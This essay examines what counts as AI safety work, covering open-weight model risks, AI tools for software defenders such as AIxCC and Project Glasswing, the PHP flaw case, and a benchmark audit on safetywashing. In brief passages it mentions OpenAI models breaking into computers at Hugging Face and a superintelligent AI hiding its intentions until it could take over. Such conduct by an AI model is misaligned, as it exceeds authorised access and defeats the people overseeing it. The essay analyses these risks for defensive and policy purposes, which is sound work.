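Too few people succeeded in either group for this result to show that language models were useless. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with the models cutting a novice's chance of success by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6 percent to about 12 percent.

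Other results suggest that the models helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55 percent of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models were worst at the DNA task, where they often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

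Results from written tests are very different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and related programming tasks from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. Developers who rely on such tests may therefore overestimate how much a model would help a novice in a laboratory.

The trial is fairly good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not make ordinary novices competent virologists within eight weeks. It is much weaker evidence about trained biologists, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. It also left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, steps that would make a real project harder. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, because both the models and people's skill at using them will improve.

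The trial used closed models, but it has some bearing on gpt-oss. Participants could use o3, among other models, and even after Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss, it was no better than o3 at biology overall. Together, the two studies suggest that releasing gpt-oss gave novices little practical help in a laboratory. They can't show the same for the much stronger open models of late 2026.

### How far open models trail closed ones

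Epoch AI estimated that from January to late May 2026, the best open models were on average four months behind the best closed ones on an index that combines many tests of general ability. For each day, it took the best open model then available and looked for the last date on which the best closed model had not been clearly better. This method is generous to open models because it counts one as having caught up if there is even a modest chance that it has. If the open model must have the higher estimated score, the gap is six months.

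Epoch AI gives two further reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers train for the public ones. Developers of closed models also leave some of their best models unreleased, so the index can't include them.

AISI measured hacking ability separately. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks and from nearly seven months earlier on long simulated attacks. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking at its release, but found it significantly weaker than the strongest American models.

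| Evaluator | Date in 2026 | What it compared | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | General ability | 4, or 6 by the stricter method |
| CAISI, according to Mondaq | May | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | About 8 |
| CAISI, according to Mondaq | July | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 |
| AISI | July | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | October | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

These estimates don't show a steady trend, since they come from different tests and different models. AISI and CAISI later tested Kimi K3, a stronger open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to the technology site The Decoder, it beat GLM-5.2 at hacking but was still far behind the leading American models. A reasonable summary is that open models are about half a year behind the leading models at hacking, and perhaps a little less in general ability.

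### What a lag of four months means

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks, on 3 September 2026. If open models trail by four months, one of similar general ability will be available in early January 2027. If they trail by six or seven months in hacking, an open model with the skills that OpenAI withheld will follow in March or early April. Its users will be able to remove any refusals it has.

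However, the past gap doesn't reliably predict how long open models will take to match a sudden jump. Two closed models released in April 2026 showed some of the largest improvements in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing, and AISI warned that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat them. Withholding a model may also lengthen the gap, because some developers train their models on the answers of a competitor's model (distillation), which they can't do if they can't use that model.

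A lag of a few months between a closed model and a comparable open one can be valuable if defenders use it well. Suppose they can use the closed model from the day of its release, and need one month to find the flaws it reveals in their software and four more to get repairs to users. If the lag is four months, attackers have the open model for one month while the flaws remain, but if it is six and a half months, defenders finish six weeks before attackers get the model. Repair times also differ, so the same lag can be enough for a company that updates its software automatically and useless to a hospital with old equipment that nobody maintains.

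Publishing security fixes can help attackers. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks. The fixes were public, but Firefox hadn't yet delivered them to users. The model did this for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. Just over a year earlier, gpt-oss had failed every simulated network attack it attempted without hints. The tasks were different, but the 2024 judgement that open models added little risk in this area needs to be reassessed.

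### Openness as protection

Some people think that restricting powerful models would be more dangerous than sharing them. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, argued against proposals to license the development of advanced models. He compared a general model to a computer or a pen, which nobody can make impossible to misuse. He concluded that the only way to prevent misuse is to give the public a restricted service while a few companies keep the full model.

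Howard thought this difference in power would be unsustainable if AI became very powerful. Ambitious people would try to join the companies that had full access, and thieves would try to steal the weights, which are easy to copy. Governments would have trouble regulating companies whose tools were better than their own. In 2015, OpenAI's founders made a similar argument against concentrated power, but Howard was mainly worried about the effects of safety rules.

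He preferred to regulate how people use AI, especially in medicine and other risky fields, and to protect sensitive equipment. For example, securing every DNA printer that could make a dangerous organism would be a big job, but smaller and less intrusive than controlling all the world's computers. He also expected most people to use open models to create and protect, so society could draw on far more expertise than one company has.

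GPT-6 Astra fits part of his prediction, since OpenAI has the full model and most customers get a version that refuses some tasks. But he also claimed that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does harm only when somebody uses it. The Hugging Face breach happened while OpenAI was still testing the models involved, so rules that applied only to finished products would have come too late.

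Kapoor and colleagues also argue that open models could make society more resilient to failures and attacks. When many services depend on one model, a single flaw can affect all of them, much as the Meltdown and Spectre attacks exploited processor flaws shared by a huge number of computers. If developers can adapt open models in different ways, their products may not all fail together.

This benefit depends on how much the adapted models differ. According to Mondaq, about 40 percent of new adapted models on Hugging Face are based on Alibaba's Qwen models. Fine-tuning one Qwen model for law and another for cookery probably leaves many of the same weaknesses in both.

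Resilience also includes defences that work whatever model an attacker has. A hospital with good backups can recover from an attack by a person, a closed model or an open one. This is a strong reason to fund such defences but a weaker one to publish a dangerous model, because the defences would be just as useful without it and take time to build. The argument for release is strongest when defenders couldn't otherwise get a comparable model and can act on what they learn before attackers do.

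### The case for limits

In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander partly revised the position he had taken against OpenAI in 2015. He and other critics had expected advanced AI to consist of clever algorithms, so that anyone who obtained them could compete with the best laboratories. Progress turned out to require enormous computing power as well. People who download a model can use it, but most can't turn it into a better one.

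Alexander still thought that open-weight release probably couldn't continue in the long term, because criminals would use strong models for hacking and perhaps for biological attacks. But he called himself neutral and declined to campaign for a ban. He argued that politicians rarely act before a disaster and often overreact after one, so campaigners should save their influence for dangers where acting after the first disaster would be too late. He put a takeover by superintelligent AI in this group, since such a system would hide its intentions until it could win. Governments would notice criminal hacking once it caused billions of dollars in damage, and would then step in.

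He found biological attacks more frightening but expected them to give some warning too, because past attackers have mostly been incompetent and AI will make them twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. He acknowledged that attacks are rare and AI progress is fast, so there might be no attempt between those two points.

Some invented numbers illustrate how serious this problem is. Going from 2 times to 1,000 times as effective takes about nine doublings, or three years if each takes four months. If attempts average one a year, the chance of none in that time is about 5 percent (e⁻³). If they average one every three years, it is about 37 percent (e⁻¹). Alexander thought attempts would become more frequent as AI made them easier, which would improve the odds of a warning.

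A greater weakness in his plan is that a ban can't recall models people already have. If the first serious attack comes when the best open models are only slightly dangerous, a ban can still prevent most of the harm. But if it comes later, perhaps because nobody tried earlier, attackers can keep using every model published before the ban. Waiting for a disaster makes more sense for hosted models, which a company can switch off the same day.

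Alexander accepted some of this risk because he thought that if AI became essential to ordinary life, people who owned their models would be freer than people who rented them under a company's rules. He also thought supporters of open models deserved a chance to prove him wrong.

### Positions of companies and governments

In July 2026, 25 companies and other organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter against early restrictions on open models. According to The News International's *Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft defend open-weight AI against proposed US bans*, they argued that open weights let smaller companies compete and outsiders find flaws, and that American limits would only move the work abroad. OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed later, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. Most of the signatories have business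 interests in open models. The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, which compete with theirs on price.

Anthropic didn't sign, but said it supports open-weight models without dangerous capabilities. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory government safety reviews of open and closed models alike. Anthropic would gain from limits on cheaper competitors, but the proposal also has a sound reason, since a review is most useful before an irreversible step.

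In August the White House told American AI companies that its new voluntary testing programme would not cover open-weight models from Chinese competitors, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The government would therefore test models that their developers can withdraw after release, but not these, which nobody can withdraw. Chinese developers might have refused to take part anyway. CAISI can still test their models after release, which helps defenders prepare but can't stop a dangerous release.

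China's government may have more influence over open models than America's. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes the controls on advanced AI that China proposed in October. The criteria include training with at least 10²⁶ calculations, having at least two trillion parameters and ranking among the world's top ten models. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations, roughly a seventeenth of the threshold. If meeting any one criterion is enough, the ranking could affect open models sooner than the computing threshold.

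The draft was open for comment until 15 November. It would still let foreigners use certain Chinese models through websites and apps, so a developer could comply by hosting a model instead of publishing it. Foreign users would then lose the independence that made open models attractive, though models they had already downloaded would keep working.

### Whether a release is safety work

The studies of gpt-oss and of laboratory novices are clearly safety work, because they help people decide what to release and what to defend against. Publishing a model may also be safety work, depending on the model.

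Small models published for research have the best claim to being AI safety work. If a developer releases the training data and intermediate versions along with the weights, outsiders can study how faults such as sycophancy develop. A model well behind the frontier adds little to what attackers can already do, and alignment researchers may not be able to get such detailed access any other way. A donor could reasonably fund such releases from a safety budget.

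A release near the frontier is much harder to justify in this way. It may speed up AI progress, because other developers can build on it, or slow it down, because cheap open models may make investors less willing to fund the next closed one. The Straits Times reports that Kimi K3 raised doubts about the billions of dollars going into American data centres. Developers also have commercial reasons to publish such models without help from donors. Someone who wants safety funding for one should explain which defenders lack a good enough model now, what they would do with this one, and why they would finish before attackers use it.

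## AI tools for defenders

Attackers and defenders can both use a published general model, and whoever is quicker gains more. Some projects instead build tools specifically for defenders, such as software that repairs security flaws and systems that detect a new disease early. Such a tool can reduce the harm people do with AI even if we learn nothing from it about how to align a model, so the case for calling it safety work is stronger than for a translation model or AlphaFold.

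### From Bostrom to defensive acceleration

Bostrom proposed differential technological development in a 2002 paper on threats to human survival. He thought people probably couldn't stop a technology with large commercial potential, but could still influence which technologies came first. In biotechnology, for example, he wanted to speed up vaccines, diagnostic tests and protective gear, and delay biological weapons.

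In November 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed defensive acceleration, or "d/acc". He wanted people to build technology that makes protection easier than attack, such as secure software and better ventilation against airborne disease. He also wanted this protection to be decentralised, because a defence that depends on a single government or company gives it power over everyone the defence protects.

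Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, applied the idea to AI tools in March 2025. It listed three kinds that could help people avoid catastrophes:

- Tools for better judgement, such as forecasting and fact-checking systems. Elicit would belong here.
- Tools for coordination, which might help rival countries negotiate a treaty or check that the other side is keeping it.
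- Tools against particular dangers, such as monitoring for new pathogens, stronger information security and automated alignment research.

Forethought argued that developing a defensive tool even a few months sooner could matter if it then arrived before the danger it guards against. People could speed up development by collecting training data, building software around existing models, or persuading AI companies to devote computing power to it. Anyone can start this work without the agreement between many parties that delaying a dangerous technology usually requires.

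Forethought suggested that about 30 percent of the people working on existential risk should concentrate on these tools. One reader put the figure closer to 5 percent, arguing that somebody will build them anyway because politicians and companies already want better forecasts and negotiating tools. Forethought replied that it wanted the tools sooner, even if only slightly. It also warned that coordination tools could help a small group seize power and keep it.

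### When a defensive tool helps

A defensive tool reduces danger if it helps defenders more than attackers, if defenders adopt it before attackers adopt something equivalent, and if it arrives sooner than it otherwise would have. Timing matters more for some tools than for others. The makers of a sensor that detects airborne viruses can give it to everyone, because it is of little use to an attacker. A program that finds security flaws is useful to both sides, so its makers have to think about who gets it first.

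Software security is a good place to test these ideas, because attacks are common and people count the flaws they find and fix. A security flaw is a mistake that lets an outsider make a program do something its developers never intended, such as reveal passwords. Someone has to find the flaw, confirm it, and write and publish a fix. Everyone who runs the program then has to install it.

Much of the world's software contains open-source components, which anyone may read and reuse. Most have only a few maintainers. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard on widely used open-source projects, which found that in 94 percent of them, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90 percent of the code added in a year.

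### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, a similar agency for health. Teams had to build systems that could find and fix flaws in open-source software without human help. Forty-two teams competed. After a semifinal in August 2024, DARPA awarded the best seven teams $2 million each (DARPA, 2024).

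*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes how the contest worked. The organisers planted flaws in real programs, including healthcare software. They wrote most of the flaws by hand so that a language model couldn't recall them from its training data. In the final, the systems ran for around 143 hours, and each team had $85,000 to spend on computing and $50,000 on language models.

Teams earned three to six points for fixing a flaw but only one or two for proving it existed. This favored the work defenders need most, since an attacker has no use for a fix. Late answers scored half as much as immediate ones, and teams lost points for inaccurate submissions. Most teams combined language models with fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs until one makes it fail. A model can read the code and suggest inputs, and running them shows whether the suspected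 flaw is real.

| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 37 percent | 86 percent (54 of 63) |
| Planted flaws fixed | 25 percent | 68 percent (43 of 63) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

These figures come from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) and DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. DARPA first counted 70 planted flaws in the final and later corrected the total to 63, so older reports give lower percentages. The percentages for the final combine the results of all seven systems, and a defender who used only one might do worse. The organisers also changed the tasks and budgets after the semifinal, so the rise since then doesn't measure progress alone.

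DARPA put the cost at about $152 per successful task, but finding a flaw and fixing it counted as separate tasks. The teams spent about $359,000 in total and fixed 43 planted flaws, which works out to roughly $8,300 per fix. This overstates the cost of a fix because the money also paid for everything else the teams did. Even at that price, the systems were cheap compared with the rewards companies pay for reports of flaws, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars.

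The teams had agreed in advance to publish their systems as open source, according to DARPA, and four did so on the day of the results. The finalists then looked for flaws in real software. By March 2026 they had found 83 in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, Cybersecurity Dive reports, and DARPA had paid them $830,000 for this work.

Companies that run critical infrastructure were much slower to take up the free tools. Theori, which came third in the contest, had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. Some thought their own security staff were good enough, and others were interested but couldn't get permission.

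AI companies were working on similar technology, so DARPA probably didn't speed up its development by years. But DARPA's finalists started publishing working systems about eight months before Anthropic announced a much stronger model for the same job. The prizes also paid for work on open-source programs, whose users mostly pay nothing to keep them secure.

### Stronger models for chosen defenders

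In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company didn't release it to the public. Instead it started Project Glasswing, which gave the model to organisations whose software many others depend on. IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race* lists 12 named partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and about 40 more organisations that joined later. Anthropic committed $100 million in usage credits for the model.

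Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a report on the project's first weeks, explains why Anthropic gave defenders early access to the model. No company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of such a model, and other companies would soon have models just as capable. Anthropic hoped defenders would repair the most important software before then. The partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

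OpenAI's Daybreak programme began in May and was open to more organisations. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches Daybreak for AI-Powered Vulnerability Detection and Patch Validation* (2026) describes three levels of access. Ordinary users got GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders got a version with fewer restrictions on security work. Specialists who test systems by attacking them with the owner's permission could apply for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model. *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* (Mboizi, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access and support, to be used over six months.

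Security expert Bruce Schneier called Glasswing a fantastic publicity move and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier on Security, 2026). Some evidence supports him. According to IDM, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4 percent on expert-level hacking tasks set by the UK's AI Security Institute and Mythos Preview averaged 68.6 percent, a difference within the margin of error. Anthropic cites other tests in which Mythos did best. Either way, the public could use a comparable model by May, though with safeguards, so Glasswing's partners had only a short head start.

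### Finding flaws is faster than fixing them

Anthropic also searched open-source projects with its models and publishes running totals of what it has reported. The May figures below come from a mailing-list post on Openwall (2026), and the November figures from Anthropic (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
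| Share known to be fixed | 6 percent | 12 percent |
| Not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws that were fixed doubled, but the number waiting for a fix tripled. Some of the reports are false alarms, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, so the true backlog is smaller than the count. In May Anthropic also pointed out that most of its reports were less than 90 days old, the time maintainers customarily get before anyone publishes the details. By November the age of the reports no longer explained much of the backlog. Even if all 629 fixes were for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60 percent of those early flaws still had no known fix after more than five months.

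Schneier found the low number of fixes suspicious and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details. But Anthropic publishes a coded fingerprint of each finding, so outsiders can check later that nobody has altered it. Until Anthropic reveals the details, they have to trust Anthropic, or the firms it hires, about how serious the flaws are.

Maintainers are receiving reports of flaws faster than they can fix them. By November Anthropic's models had found 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94 percent to be real. Maintainers were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-written reports from other people, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. In March HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting flaws, paused one for open-source software because maintainers couldn't keep up.

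Flaws get fixed much faster when an organisation owns the code and pays people to maintain it. Anthropic reports that business customers fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a tool based on one of its public models.

OpenAI tried to relieve volunteer maintainers with a programme called Patch the Planet. It pays security experts, many of them from the DARPA finalist Trail of Bits, to check the findings, remove duplicates and bring maintainers a finished fix. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that maintainers had accepted 37 fixes by the programme's announcement in June. Trail of Bits later counted 2,036 reports and 466 accepted fixes, or 23 percent, nearly twice Anthropic's share. The two companies dealt with different projects, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that maintainers need finished fixes more than information about bugs.

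### The PHP flaws

A case from October 2026 shows both the promise and the danger of using AI to find flaws. The maintainers of PHP, the programming language that about 70 percent of websites run on, had known about an underlying mistake in it since 2024, but nobody had worked out how an attacker could use it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) reports that the security firm Calif started examining PHP with OpenAI's models on 30 July, at the PHP Foundation's request. By 11 August, Calif had shown that an attacker could take control of a server. OpenAI researchers found the same flaw that day, and another firm, Wiz, found it independently.

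The maintainers needed two months to write the fix. Meanwhile, OpenAI and its partners warned organisations that could protect many websites at once. One was Cloudflare, which filters traffic to websites and switched on its protection about nine hours before the announcement. The maintainers published the fix on 21 October, a day earlier than planned, because details had leaked.

Attackers reacted within hours. Cloudflare soon counted millions of attempts, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, which relays reports from WIRED and the Guardian. As of 24 October, the PHP Foundation knew of no successful attack, but Amazon's security team said attackers were exploiting the flaw broadly. Many sites couldn't simply update. According to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026), 73 percent of PHP installations run unsupported versions, and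 the foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors.

Tom's Hardware notes that one could call the flaws effectively harmless until AI made them usable. Whether looking for them was wise depends on how likely attackers were to find them anyway. Publishing a fix protects the sites that install it but shows attackers how to attack the rest. Suppose 40 percent of sites stay unprotected after the fix comes out. If defenders had not looked, every site would have been exposed once an attacker found the flaw. Looking for it therefore reduces the expected number of exposed sites only if attackers had more than a 40 percent chance of finding it themselves. If 73 percent of sites stay unprotected, the threshold is 73 percent. Filters such as Cloudflare's lower the threshold because they also protect sites that never update.

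In 2024, when no known method could exploit the mistake, that chance was probably small. By August 2026, three groups using AI had found a way to exploit it before the fix came out, and open-weight models were only about half a year behind the leading ones at hacking. Attackers would probably have found it soon, and they would have used it in secret first. So the search was probably worthwhile, but mainly because powerful models were spreading.

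### Does AI favor the defender?

The PHP researchers used the same skills an attacker would, and OpenAI's test results show how hard it is to improve only the defensive ones. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which was built for defenders, scored 85.6 percent on a test of reproducing known flaws, compared with 81.8 percent for the ordinary GPT-5.5. On a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, it scored 39.5 percent, compared with 26 percent. Its advantage was therefore larger on the test closest to attacking. Part of this advantage may come from refusing fewer requests, which would also be useful to an attacker.

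AI can also help attackers move faster. Himanshu Anand, a security researcher quoted in The Hacker News, said that AI can turn a published fix into a working attack in 30 minutes. But health care takes an average of 491 days to patch a flaw, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors, according to an ARPA-H official in Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. An attacker needs only one hospital that hasn't updated, and AI can help find it.

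In Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the end, though he accepts that attackers may adopt it earlier. Companies neglect security today because new features bring in money, while the cost of a flaw often falls on somebody else. If AI makes programming almost free, companies no longer have to choose between adding features and fixing flaws. AI may eventually help programmers prove mathematically that large programs are free of certain flaws. A small hospital that can't afford a security team could have AI agents install updates and watch its network day and night.

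His example of a nearly flawless program is TeX, which typesets mathematical texts. Its author, Donald Knuth, stopped adding features in 1990 and has only corrected mistakes since. But TeX is safe partly because it stopped changing, and when programming is almost free, companies may well add features faster. If they add new flaws as quickly as AI removes old ones, defenders will not gain an advantage over attackers.

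The argument about hospitals is stronger because it addresses the slowest step, and it also suggests what to do now. Barak wants companies and governments to put at least as much effort into getting good tools to defenders as into keeping them from attackers, and to help smaller organisations with routine work such as updates. He estimates the long-run balance without giving measurements, and OpenAI sells the kind of tool he recommends. His forecast may be right, but hospitals also have to get through the years before it comes true.

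### Choosing who gets access

DARPA's finalists and Anthropic both tried to help defenders, but only the finalists released their systems to everyone. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations because it thought a general release would be dangerous. The finalists' systems relied on language models, and during the contest the teams used models hosted by AI companies. Publishing the software around a hosted model shares less than publishing a model's weights.

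According to its developer, Mythos Preview was not a limited system. Glasswing's success is therefore weak evidence about whether sharing limited AI is safe. It instead supports a policy of restricting a dangerous model and using the delay to repair software. OpenAI did something similar when it built the public version of GPT-6 Astra to refuse advanced security tasks.

Selecting which defenders get access also has drawbacks. The first to benefit from Glasswing were mostly large companies that already had good security teams, though their customers benefit when these companies fix widely used products. OpenAI wrote that powerful defensive tools "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few", but it still decides who qualifies for its strongest ones. Buterin wanted to avoid this kind of dependence on a single company.

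Sharing information about a new flaw raises the same problem. After the PHP case, OpenAI proposed a plan for deciding who hears about such flaws before the public does. Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026) lists the plan's criteria: an organisation's role in protecting others, how long it needs to act, and whether it can handle sensitive information. Telling more organisations protects more people but makes a leak more likely. The PHP details leaked even though OpenAI and its partners had tried to control who knew.

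The companies also have a commercial interest in these programmes, since they sell protection from a danger that models like theirs increase, though the protection can still be useful. Giving defenders early access to a stronger hacking model is a separate decision from building it, and can be safety work even if building it is not. If Anthropic would have trained Mythos anyway, Glasswing's contribution was the defenders' head start and the credits.

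Of the tools considered so far, those for software defence have the strongest case for being called AI safety work. They reduce a recognised harm from AI, and people can check whether they work by counting the flaws that defenders fix before attackers use them. Secure software would also give a model fewer ways to break into other computers, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face. The case is strongest for work that no customer pays for, such as writing fixes for volunteer maintainers and updating old systems in hospitals. A donor who funded another program to find flaws would mostly add to the thousands that nobody has had time to fix.

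## Tests for what counts as AI safety

Donors can judge a tool for defenders partly by counting the flaws it helps people repair. Most work called AI safety produces nothing so easy to count, which makes the label easy to misuse. "Safetywashing" became a popular word for this misuse in 2022, though at least one person who worked on AI ethics remembers hearing it often in 2018.

Critics modelled the term "safetywashing" on "greenwashing", the environmentalists' word for companies making themselves look greener than they are. In a well-known example, the oil company Chevron reportedly spent little on a two-acre butterfly preserve it owns in southern California and many millions on television advertisements about it. Greenwashing can still do some good. Hotel signs that discourage guests from having their towels washed probably save a little water, even if the hotel mainly wants a smaller bill.

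The AI case that prompted the complaint was a start-up that planned to train a model to operate every software tool in the world. The company called this the "safest path to general intelligence", apparently because the model would collect feedback about what people want. By that reasoning, almost any popular AI product is safety work, since nearly all collect feedback. The label can also mislead people about their own work. One person left a well-paid job for an AI policy traineeship at the European Parliament, and later admitted choosing work that looked like a contribution to AI safety without a good explanation of how it would help.

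Researchers have proposed three ways to decide whether work counts as AI safety: measuring its effect, requiring a written argument for it, and agreeing on a definition.

### Measuring safety apart from capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything besides general ability. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. If more capable models score higher on a "safety" benchmark regardless of what their developers do about safety, a company can train a bigger model and report the higher score as progress on safety.

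The audit had five steps:

1. The team ran 26 chat models on 12 ordinary capability benchmarks, which covered subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
2. They rescaled each benchmark so that the average score was 0 and the standard deviation was 1. This stopped a benchmark from counting for more just because its scores were more spread out.
3. They looked for the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most, a technique known as principal component analysis. This one combination captured about 71 percent of the variation among the models. A model's value on it is its capability score.
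4. They ran the same models on a safety benchmark, reversing the scale where necessary so that a higher score always meant a safer model.
5. They ranked the models by capability and by safety and calculated how well the two rankings agreed.

The capability score of model *i* is the sum over benchmarks *j* of *B*ᵢⱼ*w*ⱼ, where *B*ᵢⱼ is the model's rescaled score and *w*ⱼ is the benchmark's weight. The weights are chosen to spread the models' capability scores as widely as possible, provided the squares of the weights add up to 1. With only two benchmarks, whose scores tend to rise together, each weight would be 1/√2, or about 0.71. A model one standard deviation above average on both would then score about 1.41.

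Ren and colleagues also compared the safety scores with the amount of computing used to train each model, where they could find or estimate it. The results were much the same, because models that take more computing to train are usually more capable.

### An example with five models

Here are invented scores for five models on three safety benchmarks. Higher always means safer.

| Model | Capability score | Truthfulness | Resisting tricks | Avoiding flattery |
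|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | 35 | 50 | 70 |
| B | −1 | 48 | 30 | 74 |
| C | 0 | 45 | 80 | 58 |
| D | 1 | 60 | 65 | 61 |
| E | 3 | 72 | 40 | 40 |

When no two models tie, the rank correlation is

1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. For five models this simplifies to 1 − Σ*d*²/20. A correlation of 1 means that the more capable model is always the safer one, −1 means that it is always the less safe one, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated.

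The models rank in the same order on truthfulness as on capability, except that B and C swap places. Each moves one rank, so Σ*d*² is 2 and the correlation is 0.9. For resisting tricks, Σ*d*² is 18 and the correlation is 0.1, and for avoiding flattery, Σ*d*² is 36 and the correlation is −0.8.

Suppose a developer announces a sixth model, more capable than E, that scores 80 on truthfulness. That is roughly what you would expect given its capability, so it's no evidence of special work on truthfulness. A score of 80 for avoiding flattery would be much more impressive, because it would go against the trend.

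### What the audit found

Ren and colleagues needed a standard for what counts as a high correlation. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, so a safety benchmark with a similar figure is hard to tell apart from one more test of capability. They treated anything below 0.40 as low. These are some of their results for chat models:

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
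|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common falsehoods | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite tricks | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
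| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge that could help make weapons | −0.88 |

QuALITY is on the list because researchers use it in experiments on supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks in the audit correlated closely with capability. On others, including those for sycophancy and dangerous knowledge, more capable models did worse.

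The choice of measure can matter more than the choice of topic. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 70 percent confidence are right 70 percent of the time. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. It is the sum of calibration error and a second term, *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is how often the model is right. A model that always states 70 percent confidence and is right 70 percent of the time scores 0.21, while one that always states 90 percent and is right 90 percent of the time scores 0.09. Lower is better, so the second model appears better calibrated, although both are perfectly calibrated and it is only more accurate. Among the chat models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with good Brier scores and 0.20 with good scores on a measure of calibration error alone.

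Ren and colleagues think that people are bad at guessing in advance whether a safety test will track capability. One could plausibly argue that resistance to deliberately misleading inputs is separate from intelligence, or that a more intelligent model would be harder to fool. In the audit, older tests with fixed sets of misleading questions mostly tracked capability, while jailbreak tests did not.

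They say work gets mislabelled as safety research because people assume that whatever well-known safety researchers publish is safety research, companies want to look responsible, and grant applicants describe their work in terms the grantmaker likes. One of their examples is a bias test whose makers intended part of it to check ordinary question answering. Scores on that part correlated with capability at 0.77, but Google DeepMind reported them as a safety result for its Gemma models.

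The exact correlations are uncertain. Eight of the 26 chat models came from a single family, Alibaba's Qwen1.5, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests. Even if all 26 had been independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.33 would run from roughly −0.1 to 0.6. The high correlations are much more secure. For 0.81, the interval would be about 0.6 to 0.9.

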